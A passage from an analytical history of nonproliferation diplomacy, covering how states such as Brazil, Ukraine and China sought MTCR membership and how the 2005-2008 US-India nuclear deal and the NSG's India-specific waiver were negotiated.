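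South Africa cancelled two satellite launchers in June 1993. Contractors dismantled the rocket components, filled in the pits used to cast large engines and demolished X-ray equipment. The government gave commercial reasons, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *South Africa Missile Chronology* (2011) cites Western diplomats who attributed the decision to pressure from Washington, which did not want the technology to pass to an African National Congress government.

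The United States helped pay for the demolition and eased its trade restrictions on South Africa in June 1994. An agreement that October let South Africa temporarily import foreign launchers to put satellites into orbit. Even after South Africa joined the MTCR, a criminal case barred its two main arms firms from buying American defence goods, according to the Wisconsin Project's *South Africa Gives Up Nukes and Missiles; Now Gets High-Tech Imports*.

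Three months after South Africa scrapped its launchers, the United States changed its terms for supporting new MTCR members. Before then, Speier writes, applicants had to end every programme the MTCR targeted. Under the White House's *Nonproliferation And Export Control Policy* (1993), the United States would support new members that met international standards, enforced export controls and gave up "offensive ballistic missile programs". It would not help outsiders acquire launchers, but it would consider exports to members' peaceful space programmes case by case. It also discouraged members from developing new launchers, partly on grounds of "economic viability", a concern largely unrelated to weapons.

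American officials hoped that looser rules on space technology would attract members. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that five senators had urged the White House in August not to loosen them. Speier accuses the administration of gerrymandering the MTCR for Brazil, since Argentina and South Africa had already given up the rockets the new policy might have let them keep. The dates support his complaint about unequal treatment, though he is a partisan witness: the foreword to his *The Missile Technology Control Regime* (1995) mentions his dislike of the State Department, which favoured the change.

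Brazil moved its space programme to a civilian agency in February 1994 and announced that it would follow the regime's guidelines. In May 1995 the US government concluded that Russia had transferred missile technology to Brazil, but it waived the sanctions that US law required, partly to encourage Brazil to join. Brazil's Senate passed an export control law on 5 October, and the regime's members admitted Brazil six days later, on condition that its SS missile programme had ended.

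Brazil hoped that joining would let it buy guidance equipment for the VLS rocket, which the embargo had brought almost to a standstill. The rocket still failed in 1997 and 1999, and in 2003 it exploded on the ground and killed 21 people. The United States also kept making demands after Brazil joined. Secretary of State Warren Christopher pressed Brazil to sign the NPT when he visited in early 1996, according to the Brazilian Foreign Ministry's *Brazil-United States. Visit of the Secretary of State. Non-proliferation* (1996).

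Russia kept its arsenal and set conditions of its own. It wanted members to settle export disputes together, and it wanted more chances to sell controlled goods to other members and a say in the rules. Disputes over its exports continued after it joined.

Ukraine, which had inherited some of the largest Soviet missile factories, bargained hardest. Its deputy foreign minister, Boris Tarasyuk, insisted in 1993 that Ukraine "must be treated as a partner and not a subject". In March 1998 Ukraine dropped a sale of turbines for Iran's Bushehr reactor, and the United States agreed to nuclear cooperation and backed Ukraine's entry into the missile regime. Ukraine reserved the right to produce missiles. Sidhu notes that this broke the American rule that new members must give up missiles above the threshold.

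South Korea gained U.S. agreement to longer-range ballistic missiles. In 1979 it had promised the United States to limit their range to 180 km. The two governments raised the limit to the MTCR's 300 km in January 2001, and South Korea joined the regime in March. It later developed longer-range cruise missiles, and the United States lifted the last range limits in 2021.

The remaining entrants were European countries and Turkey. Hungary, which joined in 1993, had to destroy its Soviet-made Scud missiles. Poland and the Czech Republic, which joined in 1998, also destroyed old missiles, partly to get in. Turkey joined in 1997, and Bulgaria became the 34th member in 2004.

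### China's promises

At first, China rejected the guidelines altogether. Foreign Minister Qian Qichen argued in March 1991 that countries that had not taken part in the negotiations should not have to accept the resulting obligations. A few months later, the United States imposed sanctions on two Chinese firms for selling missile parts and technology to Pakistan, and blocked a sale of 20 high-speed computers.

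In November 1991 China promised orally to observe the missile regime's guidelines. It confirmed the promise in writing in February 1992, on condition that the United States lift its sanctions, which it did.

The two governments disagreed over what the promise covered. China's M-11 missile could carry 800 kg for 290 km, which China considered under the threshold. The Americans pointed out that it would fly further with a lighter load. China also rejected the stricter guidelines of January 1993, and that August the United States again imposed sanctions over transfers to Pakistan. China made more pledges in 1994 and 2000, each with some relief from sanctions, and published a missile export control list in 2002.

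In February 2004 China opened talks on joining the MTCR. Its foreign ministry said in June that the group's chairman had promised "positive consideration", according to Rediff's *China ready to join MTCR to control missile proliferation* (2004). China applied in July. The NSG admitted China that year, but the MTCR's members failed to reach consensus in Seoul in October. They did not take up the application at their next meeting. American and British officials doubted that China was carrying out its export control pledges, according to an Arms Control Association report quoted by China Digital Times. Weeks before the Seoul meeting, the State Department had extended a waiver of sanctions that could have affected $12 billion of imports from China, according to the Congressional Research Service (2005).

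Supporters of admitting China hoped membership would prevent backsliding. The Arms Control Association's *Does China Belong in the Missile Technology Control Regime?* pointed to recent improvements in China's export controls. But membership would have given China a veto. Sidhu suggests that trouble with Russia and Ukraine had made members wary of admitting another difficult exporter.

### Why the price varied

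Argentina and South Africa gave up their missile programs before they joined, and Brazil did the same but kept its space launcher. Russia and Ukraine kept the most capable missile industries of any entrants. If the members had based their demands only on how dangerous each state's missile program was, they would have required Ukraine to give up more than Argentina, whose missile was unfinished.

Outside options explain much of the difference. Argentina and Brazil depended on foreign parts, so the embargo hurt them. Russia and Ukraine could build long-range missiles and sell them abroad, so excluding them would have left two large exporters free to undercut everyone else. Speier's alternative explanation is that non-proliferation tries to stop weapons spreading further and can accept that some countries already have them. This fits Russia, a recognised nuclear-weapon state, but is less convincing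 for Ukraine, which had given up its nuclear weapons and still kept the right to produce missiles.

The early entrants may also have given up less than it seems, because a government that already wants to end a programme loses little by trading it for membership. Argentina's civilian government had its own reasons to take a missile project away from the air force. Bowen traces Brazil's policy change partly to the end of military rule, better relations with Argentina and hopes of a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. The Arms Control Association's *Stemming the Spread of Missiles* argues that such countries gave up missiles because they accepted the principle of non-proliferation, not because the programmes were technically hopeless. With so few cases, it is hard to separate these motives from American pressure.

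In all six cases in the table, the applicant settled important terms with Washington before the group admitted it. American support did not always secure admission. Israel agreed in October 1991 to follow the guidelines, and Washington waived sanctions on Israel over its missile aid to South Africa. The next year, Israeli officials complained that European governments, led by France, had blocked Israel's attempt to join.

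China had more to offer than Ukraine but still failed to gain membership. It had already made several promises in exchange for relief from sanctions, so the United States could keep obtaining restraint that way without giving China a vote in the regime. When China applied to join, members could also cite past disputes over whether its exports had broken those promises.

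## The bargain between India and the United States, 1998 to August 2008

India set off three nuclear explosions on 11 May 1998 and two more on 13 May, and Pakistan answered with its own tests two weeks later. By August 2008 the United States was asking the NSG to exempt India from the 1992 rule on full-scope safeguards, an exemption it had refused to seek for Pakistan.

### Sanctions that faded

American law required President Bill Clinton to punish India and Pakistan. He had to end most aid, arms sales and government-backed credit, block some technology exports and oppose loans from international lenders. But according to the Congressional Research Service, Congress had already exempted farm credits by July 1998 to help American wheat growers, who wanted to sell to Pakistan. That autumn, Congress let Clinton waive many of the other sanctions.

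In 2001 President George W. Bush's officials hinted that they wanted to lift the remaining sanctions, above all for India. After the attacks of 11 September they needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, and on 22 September Bush lifted the sanctions imposed on both countries for their nuclear tests. According to the Arms Control Association, India's finance minister, Yashwant Sinha, said the sanctions "had no meaning" for the economy apart from some defence supplies. Sinha had good reason to play them down, but India had given up little to have them lifted. It had announced a moratorium on testing and held long talks with Strobe Talbott, the US deputy secretary of state, who describes them in a Brookings chapter (2016) as both conciliation and contest.

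The 1992 rule hurt India more, because its reactors needed fuel and it had little uranium of its own.

### "Nuclear apartheid" and the clean record

Talbott's counterpart, Jaswant Singh, defended the tests in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998) as a matter of equal security. He argued that the five recognised nuclear powers relied on their weapons and that most of their allies were protected by them. In 1995 the NPT's members had extended the treaty indefinitely, which made the division between states with and without nuclear weapons permanent. India sat between China, which had attacked it in 1962, and Pakistan, whose weapons programme China had helped without being penalised. Singh concluded that India could not accept one standard of security for the nuclear powers and their allies and another for itself. He wrote that India was now a nuclear-weapon state, and that this was not "a status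 for others to grant".

Some South Asian critics denied that India's security had worsened before its 1998 nuclear tests. An article in Himal, a magazine covering the region, argued that India was safer that year than ten years earlier because its relations with China and other neighbours had improved. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* attributes the tests to a new consensus on security and to a widespread public wish for international recognition.

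Jaswant Singh's security argument, even if correct, did not show that anyone should sell India reactors. Indian governments relied on their record to make that case. Singh wrote that India had broken no international agreement in 1974 or 1998, and Indian officials later called the country's non-proliferation record "impeccable". But the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India* says the 1974 explosion broke India's commitments to Canada and the United States to use their exports only for peaceful purposes.

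India's defence was that the 1974 explosion had been peaceful. Jaswant Singh undermined this defence in the same article by writing that India had tested in 1998 to "update and validate" the capability it demonstrated in 1974. India's claim is stronger if it means only that India did not pass bomb technology to others. But a supplier deciding whether to sell to India would care at least as much about how India had used earlier imports.

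### The promises of July 2005

The two governments started with easier subjects. In January 2004 they launched the Next Steps in Strategic Partnership, under which India strengthened its non-proliferation commitments and the United States prepared to expand trade in space, civil nuclear and dual-use technology. In June 2005 their defence ministers agreed on closer military ties, according to the Arms Control Association's *Bush Promises India Nuclear Cooperation*.

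Bush and Singh (2005) set out the main exchange on 18 July 2005 in *Joint Statement by President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh*. Bush said that India, as "a responsible state with advanced nuclear technology", should have the same benefits as other such states. This wording gave India much of the recognition it wanted without calling it a nuclear-weapon state, which the NPT did not allow. Bush promised to ask Congress to change American law and to work with allies to change the international rules. Singh promised to separate India's civilian nuclear plants from its military ones, put the civilian ones under safeguards, continue the moratorium on nuclear tests, and bring export controls into line with NSG and MTCR guidelines.

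Eleven days later, Manmohan Singh (2005) explained the terms to Parliament in *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh in Parliament on his Visit*. He told members twice that nothing in the joint statement limited India's weapons programme. He also said that India's promises were "conditional upon, and reciprocal to" American action, and that he would make sure all restrictions on India had been lifted before he opened civilian plants to inspectors. This order mattered because Congress or any member of the NSG could block what Bush had promised.

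### Which reactors India opened

When Bush visited New Delhi in March 2006, the two governments agreed on which Indian plants would come under safeguards. The Indian Ministry of External Affairs' plan, *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005* (2006), starts from the fact that India's weapons programme had grown out of its power programme and the two were still mixed together. India reserved the right to decide which plants were civilian. It could also exclude a plant with no military role from safeguards if the plant stood on a site with a military role.

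India offered to place 14 of the 22 power reactors it was running or building under safeguards. This would raise the share of its capacity under safeguards from 19% to 65% by 2014. Six of the 14 already had safeguards or were due to get them, so the plan added eight. *Nuclear separation plan* (Varadarajan, 2006) gives the timetable, under which those six would come first and the last two existing reactors would follow in 2014.

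India kept its two fast breeder reactors out of the plan. These mattered more than their number suggests because a breeder can produce more plutonium than it consumes. The Congressional Research Service (2006) reported that American specialists wanted to judge the plan by the types of plant it covered as well as the number. India named three heavy-water plants as civilian but did not offer them for inspection. In 2010 it would close CIRUS, the reactor that had made the plutonium for the 1974 test. The civilian list also included nine research institutions, one of them a cancer hospital, that India itself described as irrelevant to safeguards.

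In return, the United States promised to help India build up a fuel reserve to last the lifetime of its reactors. If supplies were still interrupted, it would bring together friendly countries such as Russia, France and Britain to restore them. India agreed to safeguards "in perpetuity", but reserved the right to take "corrective measures" if foreign fuel stopped. The plan did not define these measures, and a suspicious reader could take them to include withdrawing reactors from inspection.

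### What Congress added

American law already required full-scope safeguards for nuclear exports, so Bush needed an exemption from Congress as well as from the NSG. Both parties supported it. The House of Representatives passed its bill by 359 votes to 68 and the Senate by 85 to 12, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-India Nuclear Cooperation*. Bush signed the final bill on 18 December 2006.

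The U.S. Congress' *Henry J. Hyde United States-India Peaceful Atomic Energy Cooperation Act of 2006* (2006), known as the Hyde Act, lets the president exempt India once he finds that it has met seven conditions. India had to:

- present a credible separation plan and declare its civilian plants to the IAEA
- complete every legal step before signing a permanent safeguards agreement
- make substantial progress on an additional protocol with the IAEA
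- work with Washington towards a treaty ending the production of bomb material
- help stop enrichment and reprocessing technology from spreading
- enforce export controls and adhere to the NSG and MTCR guidelines

India could not meet the seventh condition itself, because it required the NSG to decide by consensus to allow the trade. The exemption would end if India tested a nuclear device. American nuclear exports would normally also stop if an Indian company or official made a significant transfer that broke the NSG or MTCR guidelines.

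Parts of the act conflicted with what Bush had promised in Delhi. Congress wanted any fuel reserve to match "reasonable reactor operating requirements", which could mean much less than a lifetime's supply. It also declared that if American exports stopped, the United States should try to prevent other countries from supplying India. The March plan had promised that Washington would help India find other suppliers in that case. In his *Statement on Signing the Henry J. Hyde United States-India Peaceful Atomic Energy* (2006), Bush said he was not adopting the act's statements of policy as his own. That helped India politically but did not change the binding section on tests.

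In July 2007 the two governments finished the text of the bilateral agreement that American law requires for nuclear trade, but they still read the fuel promises differently. In January 2008 Bush's officials told a House committee in confidence that the promises were not "meant to insulate India against the consequences of a nuclear explosive test". The committee's chairman released the answers that September, as the Arms Control Association reported, and Singh's opponents accused his government of leading Indians to believe the opposite. The ambiguity had probably helped both leaders, who each had to get the deal past a sceptical legislature.

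### The vote in Delhi and the board in Vienna

Singh governed with the support of communist parties, which argued that the deal made India a pawn of Washington, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Indian government survives no-confidence vote*. They withdrew their support when he decided to go ahead with the IAEA safeguards agreement. He complained that they had wanted a veto over every step of the negotiations and had wanted him to be "their bonded slave", as Katyal and Tandon (2008) reported in *Manmohan govt wins trust vote, N-deal can move on*. On 22 July 2008 he won a confidence vote by 275 to 256, with ten abstentions. UPI (2008) reported accusations of vote-buying against all parties.

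The narrow majority gave India an argument against further conditions. *India and the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) Membership* (Bano, 2013) quotes an Indian official who told The Hindu that the vote left Singh with "absolutely no wiggle room", and that India might walk away if the NSG imposed conditions. A negotiator is harder to push when he can show that his parliament would reject further concessions. Some critics thought Singh had already conceded too much. The *India-IAEA Safeguards Agreement Fact Sheet* (2008), published on the website of the Indian strategist Brahma Chellaney, objected that no other nuclear power had put its whole civilian programme under permanent inspection.

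On 1 August the IAEA's 35-member board approved the safeguards agreement by consensus. The "umbrella" agreement allowed India to add plants over time. The agency planned to start in 2009 and have all 14 reactors under safeguards by 2014 (IAEA 2008).

Many members of the IAEA's board had doubts about the safeguards agreement with India. Varadarajan (2008), in *IAEA board approves India safeguards agreement*, reports that Austria called the text "an empty shell" and that Ireland would have abstained in a vote. Several European governments worried about the words "corrective measures", which India had got into the preamble. Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's head, replied that India could end safeguards only on the same terms as other countries with this type of agreement, and that it was opening plants to inspection without being obliged to. But he said that "perpetuity is a misnomer", because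 under international law a fundamental change of circumstances can end any agreement.

India signed the agreement on 2 February 2009, after the NSG and Congress had both acted. The Hyde Act had required only the steps before signature, so Singh could keep to most of the sequence he had promised parliament.

### What India gave and what it kept

| Subject | India promised | India kept or refused | What was new |
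|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactors | Safeguards on 14 of 22 by 2014 | Eight reactors and both fast breeders outside safeguards | Eight more reactors under safeguards |
| Nuclear tests | To continue its moratorium | Refused to sign the test-ban treaty | Nothing; the moratorium dated from 1998 |
| Bomb material | To work towards a treaty ending production | Refused to stop production in the meantime | Little; India had offered to join such talks in 1998 |
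| Exports | Controls matching NSG and MTCR guidelines; no enrichment or reprocessing sales to states without them | Nothing significant | A 2005 export law and matching control lists |
| Additional protocol | Wider access for inspectors at civilian plants | Military plants outside it | The protocol, though critics called it largely symbolic |
| NPT | Nothing | Refused to join as a state without nuclear weapons | Nothing |

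India gave up much less than Argentina or South Africa had given up to join the MTCR, and several of its concessions were promises to keep doing what it already did. In exchange it could expect access to the world market in reactors and fuel, American help in securing supplies, and a place in international research projects on fusion and advanced reactors. Washington also removed five Indian space and nuclear organisations from its list of restricted buyers.

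The most serious objection, made by WILPF, an international women's peace organisation, was that imported fuel for civilian reactors would free India's own uranium for bombs. Inspectors could not prevent this even if they accounted for every gram of the imported fuel. Congress took the risk seriously enough to demand an annual estimate of whether imports had affected India's rate of weapons production. Manmohan Singh had promised parliament that he would allow no shortage of material for the weapons programme.

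The deal's defenders could answer, correctly, that India would have kept its weapons anyway and that 14 reactors under safeguards were better than six. But this compares the deal only with no deal. A tougher negotiator might have asked for safeguards on the breeders, or asked India to stop producing bomb material. India could probably have refused, since it had already lived under the 1992 rule for years without giving up its weapons.

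### Why Washington wanted the deal

American officials said they were bringing India closer to the rules. Schulte (2008), in *US Ambassador Gregory L. Schulte remarks on nuclear cooperation with India*, spoke of moving India towards "the nonproliferation mainstream". The new inspections and export controls partly support this claim. But India had already adopted many of the export controls, and the Congressional Research Service observed that the administration was asking Congress to accept weaker assurances than full-scope safeguards. It seems unlikely that Washington would have spent three years and rewritten its own law only to have eight more reactors inspected.

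Reactor sales were another motive. After the NSG exempted India, the administration urged Congress to hurry so that American firms could compete for Indian contracts. But the exemption, which Bush had sought, let every NSG member sell to India. France and Russia had draft agreements ready by September 2008, before Congress approved the American one. A government interested mainly in sales would have had reason to worry that its diplomacy would help its competitors.

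The desire to balance China better explains why Washington chose India and accepted so little in return, though the evidence is circumstantial. In 1998 Jaswant Singh had promoted India as a contributor to "a stable balance of power in Asia". In May 2001 the Washington Times ran a story about a State Department split over the sanctions, with a headline suggesting that an alliance with India could reduce China's power. The defence agreement of June 2005 also supports this explanation. The joint statement three weeks later does not mention China, but neither government would have gained by naming it.

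Congress was more open about wanting political support. In the Hyde Act it said that nuclear trade with a country outside the NPT served American interests if, among other things, the country was a democracy with a foreign policy "congruent to that of the United States". It also wanted India's help against Iran's nuclear programme. Unlike the demand about Iran, the general demand for a friendly foreign policy did not concern weapons. It is some of the clearest evidence for the political version of the cartel charge, although it was a statement of American policy and not an NSG rule.

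### Why Pakistan was refused

Two days after agreeing on the separation plan in Delhi, Bush was in Islamabad, where President Pervez Musharraf asked about civil nuclear cooperation. Bush told reporters that India and Pakistan were "different countries with different needs and different histories", according to the White House's *President Bush and President Musharraf of Pakistan Discuss Strengthened Relationship* (2006). His staff said this was a diplomatic way of saying no, at least for the moment, as AP reported in *Bush, Musharraf renew anti-terror alliance* (2006). Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice said that civil nuclear cooperation "just isn't possible", according to Outlook, an Indian magazine.

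The "histories" referred mainly to A. Q. Khan, the leading scientist of Pakistan's nuclear programme, whose network had sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. IDSA's *George Bush Puts Pakistan and Pervez Musharraf Out in the Cold* attributes the refusal to Pakistan's "dismal non-proliferation record". IDSA is an Indian defence institute and hardly neutral, but Pakistan's record was a good reason to refuse. India had misused imports in 1974, but Khan had supplied other countries' weapons programmes, and had done so far more recently.

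Pakistan also lacked most of India's other attractions. It had a military ruler, a smaller market and a close nuclear partnership with China. Washington needed Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda but was already paying for it with aid and debt relief. So the refusal alone is not enough to tell whether the deciding factor was Khan's proliferation or politics.

Pakistan asked the NSG for an exemption based on criteria that any country could meet, instead of one for India alone. Under such criteria, the NSG could have excluded Pakistan while its export record was in doubt, and Pakistan could have seen what it needed to improve. But Pakistan, and perhaps Israel, would also have had grounds to demand the same trade later, and the United States preferred an exemption for India alone.

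At the IAEA board in August 2008, Pakistan stopped opposing India's safeguards agreement and called the approval a precedent that the agency should apply without discrimination. China supported equal treatment, and ElBaradei agreed that an umbrella agreement could suit other countries outside the NPT. But accepting inspections would not allow Pakistan to import reactors from countries that followed the 1992 rule, and the exemption Washington was drafting for the NSG covered only India.

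## How the 2008 waiver for India was negotiated in Vienna

Each of the NSG's 45 members could veto the exemption that the United States wanted for India. Almost half asked for changes, and Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led the resistance. The group met in Vienna on 21 and 22 August 2008 and again from 4 to 6 September, and no member vetoed the exemption.

The NSG keeps its meetings confidential, so outsiders rely on leaked drafts, the published waiver, ministers who had to explain themselves at home, and diplomats who spoke to reporters anonymously. Many of these diplomats spoke to Siddharth Varadarajan, who covered both meetings for The Hindu. He was close to the Indian delegation, so his account is strongest on what India would accept.

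### A draft without conditions

On 6 August the United States sent its proposal to Germany, which chaired the group that year. Daryl Kimball, the head of the Arms Control Association and a leading opponent of the deal, obtained the text and published it a week later. *U.S. Proposal for India-Specific Exemption from Nuclear Suppliers Group Guidelines* (Kimball 2008) compares it with an American draft from March 2006. The older draft would have let a government sell to India only if that government was satisfied that India was still keeping its promises. The new one listed the promises but didn't make sales depend on them, a change Kimball attributes to Indian demands.

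The draft also mentioned India's "participation" in decisions on future changes to the guidelines. Kimball thought this effectively gave India a veto. That overstates what the draft said, but India could have cited the wording to claim a place in the group's discussions.

American officials probably expected to make concessions. Varadarajan (2008) reported in *For nuclear club, it's decision time on India* that they had warned India the text would be hard to get approved unchanged. He also quoted a blog comment by someone who had heard Richard Stratford, a State Department negotiator, explain that a "clean" draft left room to bargain. That account is second-hand, but it fits what happened next.

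American diplomats had been sounding out members for weeks. Argentina expected to join a consensus, according to a cable from the US Embassy in Buenos Aires, *Argentina Expects to Join Consensus on Nuclear Suppliers Group Exception for India*. But the US Embassy in Vienna (2008) reported that, before the IAEA board met on 1 August, Austria had told William Burns, a senior State Department official, that it would prefer to decide after its national elections on 28 September. That would have left Bush too little time to get the bilateral agreement through Congress before it adjourned that month.

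### Fifty amendments

At the August meeting, members proposed around 50 amendments, by the count of New Zealand's disarmament minister, Phil Goff, in Scoop's *US-India civil nuclear agreement* (2008). Canada and Japan reportedly supported some of them, so the unease went well beyond the six. The main proposals were to:

- end nuclear trade if India tested again
- bar sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to India
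- review India's behaviour at intervals
- require an additional protocol with the IAEA

Goff said that New Zealand's proposals did not include Indian membership of the NPT or the test-ban treaty. A western European diplomat quoted in *Conditions mooted for Indian nuclear waiver* (Varadarajan, 2008) said that none of the objectors was saying "we should not be doing this for India". The objectors had therefore accepted the waiver in principle from the outset and were bargaining over its terms. This made their amendments easier to defend but a later veto harder to justify, because a government that had received some of the improvements it asked for would have to explain why it still refused.

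India would not bargain with the group directly. Its external affairs minister, Pranab Mukherjee, rejected "prescriptive conditionalities" (Arms Control Association, *U.S.-Indian Nuclear Deal Reaches NSG Brink*). An Indian official argued that India had done its part under the 2005 agreement and that the Americans now had "to deliver the NSG" (Varadarajan 2008, *India says NSG clearance is U.S. responsibility*). The meeting ended with a one-sentence statement that members had exchanged views "in a constructive manner".

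### What the second draft conceded

American and Indian officials wrote the next version between themselves and agreed on it on 29 August. M. K. Narayanan, India's national security adviser, described India's limits in a television interview that day, which Varadarajan (2008) quoted in *India, U.S. agree on amended NSG draft waiver*. India did not want the waiver to include the word "testing", a ban on enrichment and reprocessing sales that singled India out, or a periodic review. Narayanan could accept a separate statement by the NSG's chairman recording members' concerns, as long as it left the exemption itself unconditional.

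The sceptics still gained some changes in the second draft, which Outlook India's *The New US Proposal* reproduces. Members now adopted the exemption "based on" India's commitments, no longer merely "in view of" them. They would also tell each other about approved sales of nuclear items to India. If a member thought that circumstances required consultations, the group would follow paragraph 16 of its existing guidelines. Under that paragraph, members confer after a buyer tests a nuclear device or breaks its safeguards agreement, and decide by consensus whether to stop supplies.

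On 2 September Howard Berman, chairman of the House Committee on Foreign Affairs, released the administration's confidential answers about its fuel promises to India. When the NSG reconvened two days later, New Zealand and Ireland were among the countries asking why the group should accept weaker terms than Washington's own. Their argument was strong because American law already ended US nuclear trade with India if it tested a weapon, but other suppliers could keep trading unless the NSG adopted a matching rule.

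Thursday, 4 September, went badly for India. The Americans met the six late into the night and made progress only on minor issues. Burns, who had come to lead the American delegation, left after a day and put John Rood, a more junior official, in charge. According to *Thirty words that saved the day* (Varadarajan, 2008), members of the Indian delegation talked about walking out, as their commerce minister had done at world trade talks in July.

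### Mukherjee's statement

Germany had been suggesting for about a month that India set out its non-proliferation policy in writing. Varadarajan traces the idea to Viktor Elbling, an official in the German foreign ministry. In mid-August Germany's foreign minister, Frank-Walter Steinmeier, raised it with Mukherjee. India first tested the idea in a letter to Steinmeier, and the Germans replied that a similar letter to all 45 members would help.

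The Dutch foreign minister, Maxime Verhagen, also took some credit. He wrote in a letter to parliament (Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken, *Brief van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken*, 2008) that after the August meeting he had urged India to make a political declaration on export controls, testing and a treaty to end the production of bomb material. The two accounts are compatible and show that the proposal came from a sceptical member as well as from the chair.

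*Statement by External Affairs Minister of India Shri Pranab Mukherjee* (Mukherjee, 2008), issued on Friday, 5 September, began with India's long-standing support for the total elimination of nuclear weapons. Mukherjee repeated that India had a "voluntary, unilateral moratorium" on tests, would not be the first to use nuclear weapons, and would not pass enrichment or reprocessing technology to states without it. He also said India was interested in becoming a supplier, particularly of thorium-based fuel.

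The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis saw little in India's statement beyond "standard boilerplate" (Lewis (2008), in *India Gets NSG Waiver*). But one European diplomat called it the turning point, and Rood said it had given the talks new momentum. India had already made most of these promises to Washington or to its own parliament, and was now repeating them to the NSG in a dated document that members could cite. A government that wanted to stop objecting could also show the statement to its public.

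The six welcomed the statement but still wanted conditions in the waiver itself. They wanted supplies to stop automatically if India tested a nuclear weapon. *Last-ditch talks on to avert NSG dead-end* (Varadarajan, 2008) reports that one of their diplomats called this "our absolute bottom line" but admitted that Russia and France opposed it more than India did. Neither country wanted a committee to decide when it had to break a contract.

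The Netherlands, supported by Norway, then asked for a reference to Mukherjee's statement in the waiver itself. India had refused to let the group attach the statement, but after some hesitation it accepted a reference.

### What the waiver allows

The final text, published as the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)* (2008), runs to little more than a page. In paragraph 1 the members restate their support for the NPT and "note the energy needs of India". Paragraph 2 lists steps that India had "voluntarily taken", all of them commitments it had already given Washington, on separating its civilian and military plants, safeguards, an additional protocol, export controls, enrichment and reprocessing technology, nuclear tests and a treaty on bomb material.

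Paragraph 3 contains the exemption. Members "may transfer" nuclear items and sell dual-use goods to India for use in its safeguarded civilian plants, despite the 1992 rule on full-scope safeguards. No government is obliged to sell. All the other guidelines still apply. Members must tell each other at each plenary which nuclear items they have approved for India, and the chairman is to consult India regularly.

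The disputes were mostly about a few phrases, which each side could read in its own favour.

| Words in the waiver | What India could claim | What the sceptics could claim |
|---|---|---|
| "Based on the commitments and actions", as India reiterated them on 5 September | Members were explaining their decision, not attaching a condition | If India breaks a commitment, the exemption loses its basis |
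| "Without prejudice to national positions thereon" | A government may judge India's conduct for itself and go on selling | A government may judge it for itself and stop |
| Members "will meet, and then act in accordance with paragraph 16" | The group can end trade only by consensus | A single member can force a meeting |
| Sensitive exports "remain subject to paragraphs 6 and 7" | India faces the same restraint as other buyers, and no ban | Suppliers must still show restraint |
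| "Consultations with India regarding proposed amendments" | The group should hear India before it changes the rules | India has no vote |

The words "without prejudice to national positions" came from Argentina and Brazil. Varadarajan reports in *NSG waiver enables member states to provide India full civil nuclear cooperation* that the two countries wanted to be able to make their own nuclear fuel and did not accept that restricting sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology was a non-proliferation measure. They wanted the phrase to protect themselves, but Indian officials thought it also weakened the link between India's promises and the exemption.

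In the second draft, a member's request for consultations would have triggered paragraph 16 without an explicit promise to meet. The final text added a duty to meet and widened the consultations to cover "all aspects" of the waiver. The six had "partnership" changed to "cooperation" because they did not want to call a country outside the NPT a partner. India's "participation" in decisions on the guidelines was reduced to "consultations".

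Many members had wanted to exclude enrichment and reprocessing technology from the waiver. They settled for a reminder of the restraint already in the guidelines, partly because the NSG was negotiating stricter rules for all such sales. One proposal would have required buyers to belong to the NPT, which India had not joined, so the Americans could tell sceptics that a general rule would soon block these sales to India. In February 2009 India's foreign secretary protested to Washington that such a ban would be a "derogation" from their bilateral agreement, according to The Hindu's *NSG all set to up-end India's clean waiver*.

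The text favours India on nuclear testing, the issue that mattered most to the six. It mentions testing only in listing India's moratorium, and it sets no automatic consequence if India breaks that moratorium. Because the group decides by consensus, any one of the six could have blocked the waiver, but once the members had adopted it, any one of India's suppliers could block its withdrawal.

Kimball (2008) thought that most governments would still stop trading with India if it tested. The waiver leaves them free to do so, and American law would require the United States to stop unless the president intervened. Russia and France were less certain to stop, since they had just fought to keep that decision for themselves. Lewis worried that India believed it had softened the consequences of a future test while other governments believed they could isolate it again, and he wrote that "one of the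 two parties is wrong."

### The night of 5 September

On Friday the plenary broke up into small groups. The Americans passed each new wording to the Indian delegation, which was staying in a hotel across the Danube, and brought back its answer. India approved a final draft shortly before 11:30 pm.

By then the reference to Mukherjee's statement had persuaded the Netherlands and Norway. Switzerland agreed by about 1 am. When the talks stopped an hour later, Austria, China, Ireland, Japan and New Zealand still had not agreed. Varadarajan (2008) reports in *Why China did what it did at NSG* that Japan agreed first, then China, and then the other three. An Indian official told him that New Zealand was last. Srivastava (2008) writes in *NSG Waiver for India* that New Zealand accepted before the talks stopped that night, but the Arms Control Association also lists it among the three that apparently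 resisted longest.

The pressure on Ireland is the best documented. Fitzgerald reported in the Irish Times (*Ireland's 'David' succumbs to nuclear 'Goliaths'*) that on 5 September Ireland's prime minister, Brian Cowen, received a call from his British counterpart, Gordon Brown, and a letter from President Nicolas Sarkozy of France. Both argued that the West should cultivate India, and Sarkozy pointed out that 25 of the 27 EU members supported the deal. Bush called that afternoon. An Irish source said there were "no raised voices and no threats", and that Bush did not mention any effect on relations with the United States.

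Meanwhile, Austrian diplomats told the Irish that three opponents were too few. "Ireland never considered going it alone," Fitzgerald's source said. In October, Ireland's foreign minister, Micheál Martin, told parliament that the country had "reluctantly" joined the consensus once a large majority supported the exemption (Oireachtas, *Dáil Éireann debate*, 2008). Even Ireland's usual allies had not backed it. Brazil and South Africa, which campaigned for nuclear disarmament alongside Ireland, strongly supported India because of their wider relations with it, and Sweden was broadly neutral.

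Other governments had similar calls. Verhagen and the Dutch prime minister spoke several times with American, Indian and European leaders, and Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice also spoke by phone during the meeting. A delegate who came out of the building at 11 pm told Varadarajan that "Presidents and Ministers" were calling to get every country on board (*Dateline Vienna*, 2008). A European diplomat said afterwards that his government had been "leaned on at the highest levels".

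Whether anybody made threats is much less clear. WILPF quoted an allegation of "nasty threats, misinformation about positions, and intimidation", but did not identify who had threatened whom. The Irish account of Bush's call contradicts the allegation in one case. Bush may have had no need to threaten anyone, because a small government could foresee what consequences it might face if it alone defied the United States, France, Britain and India.

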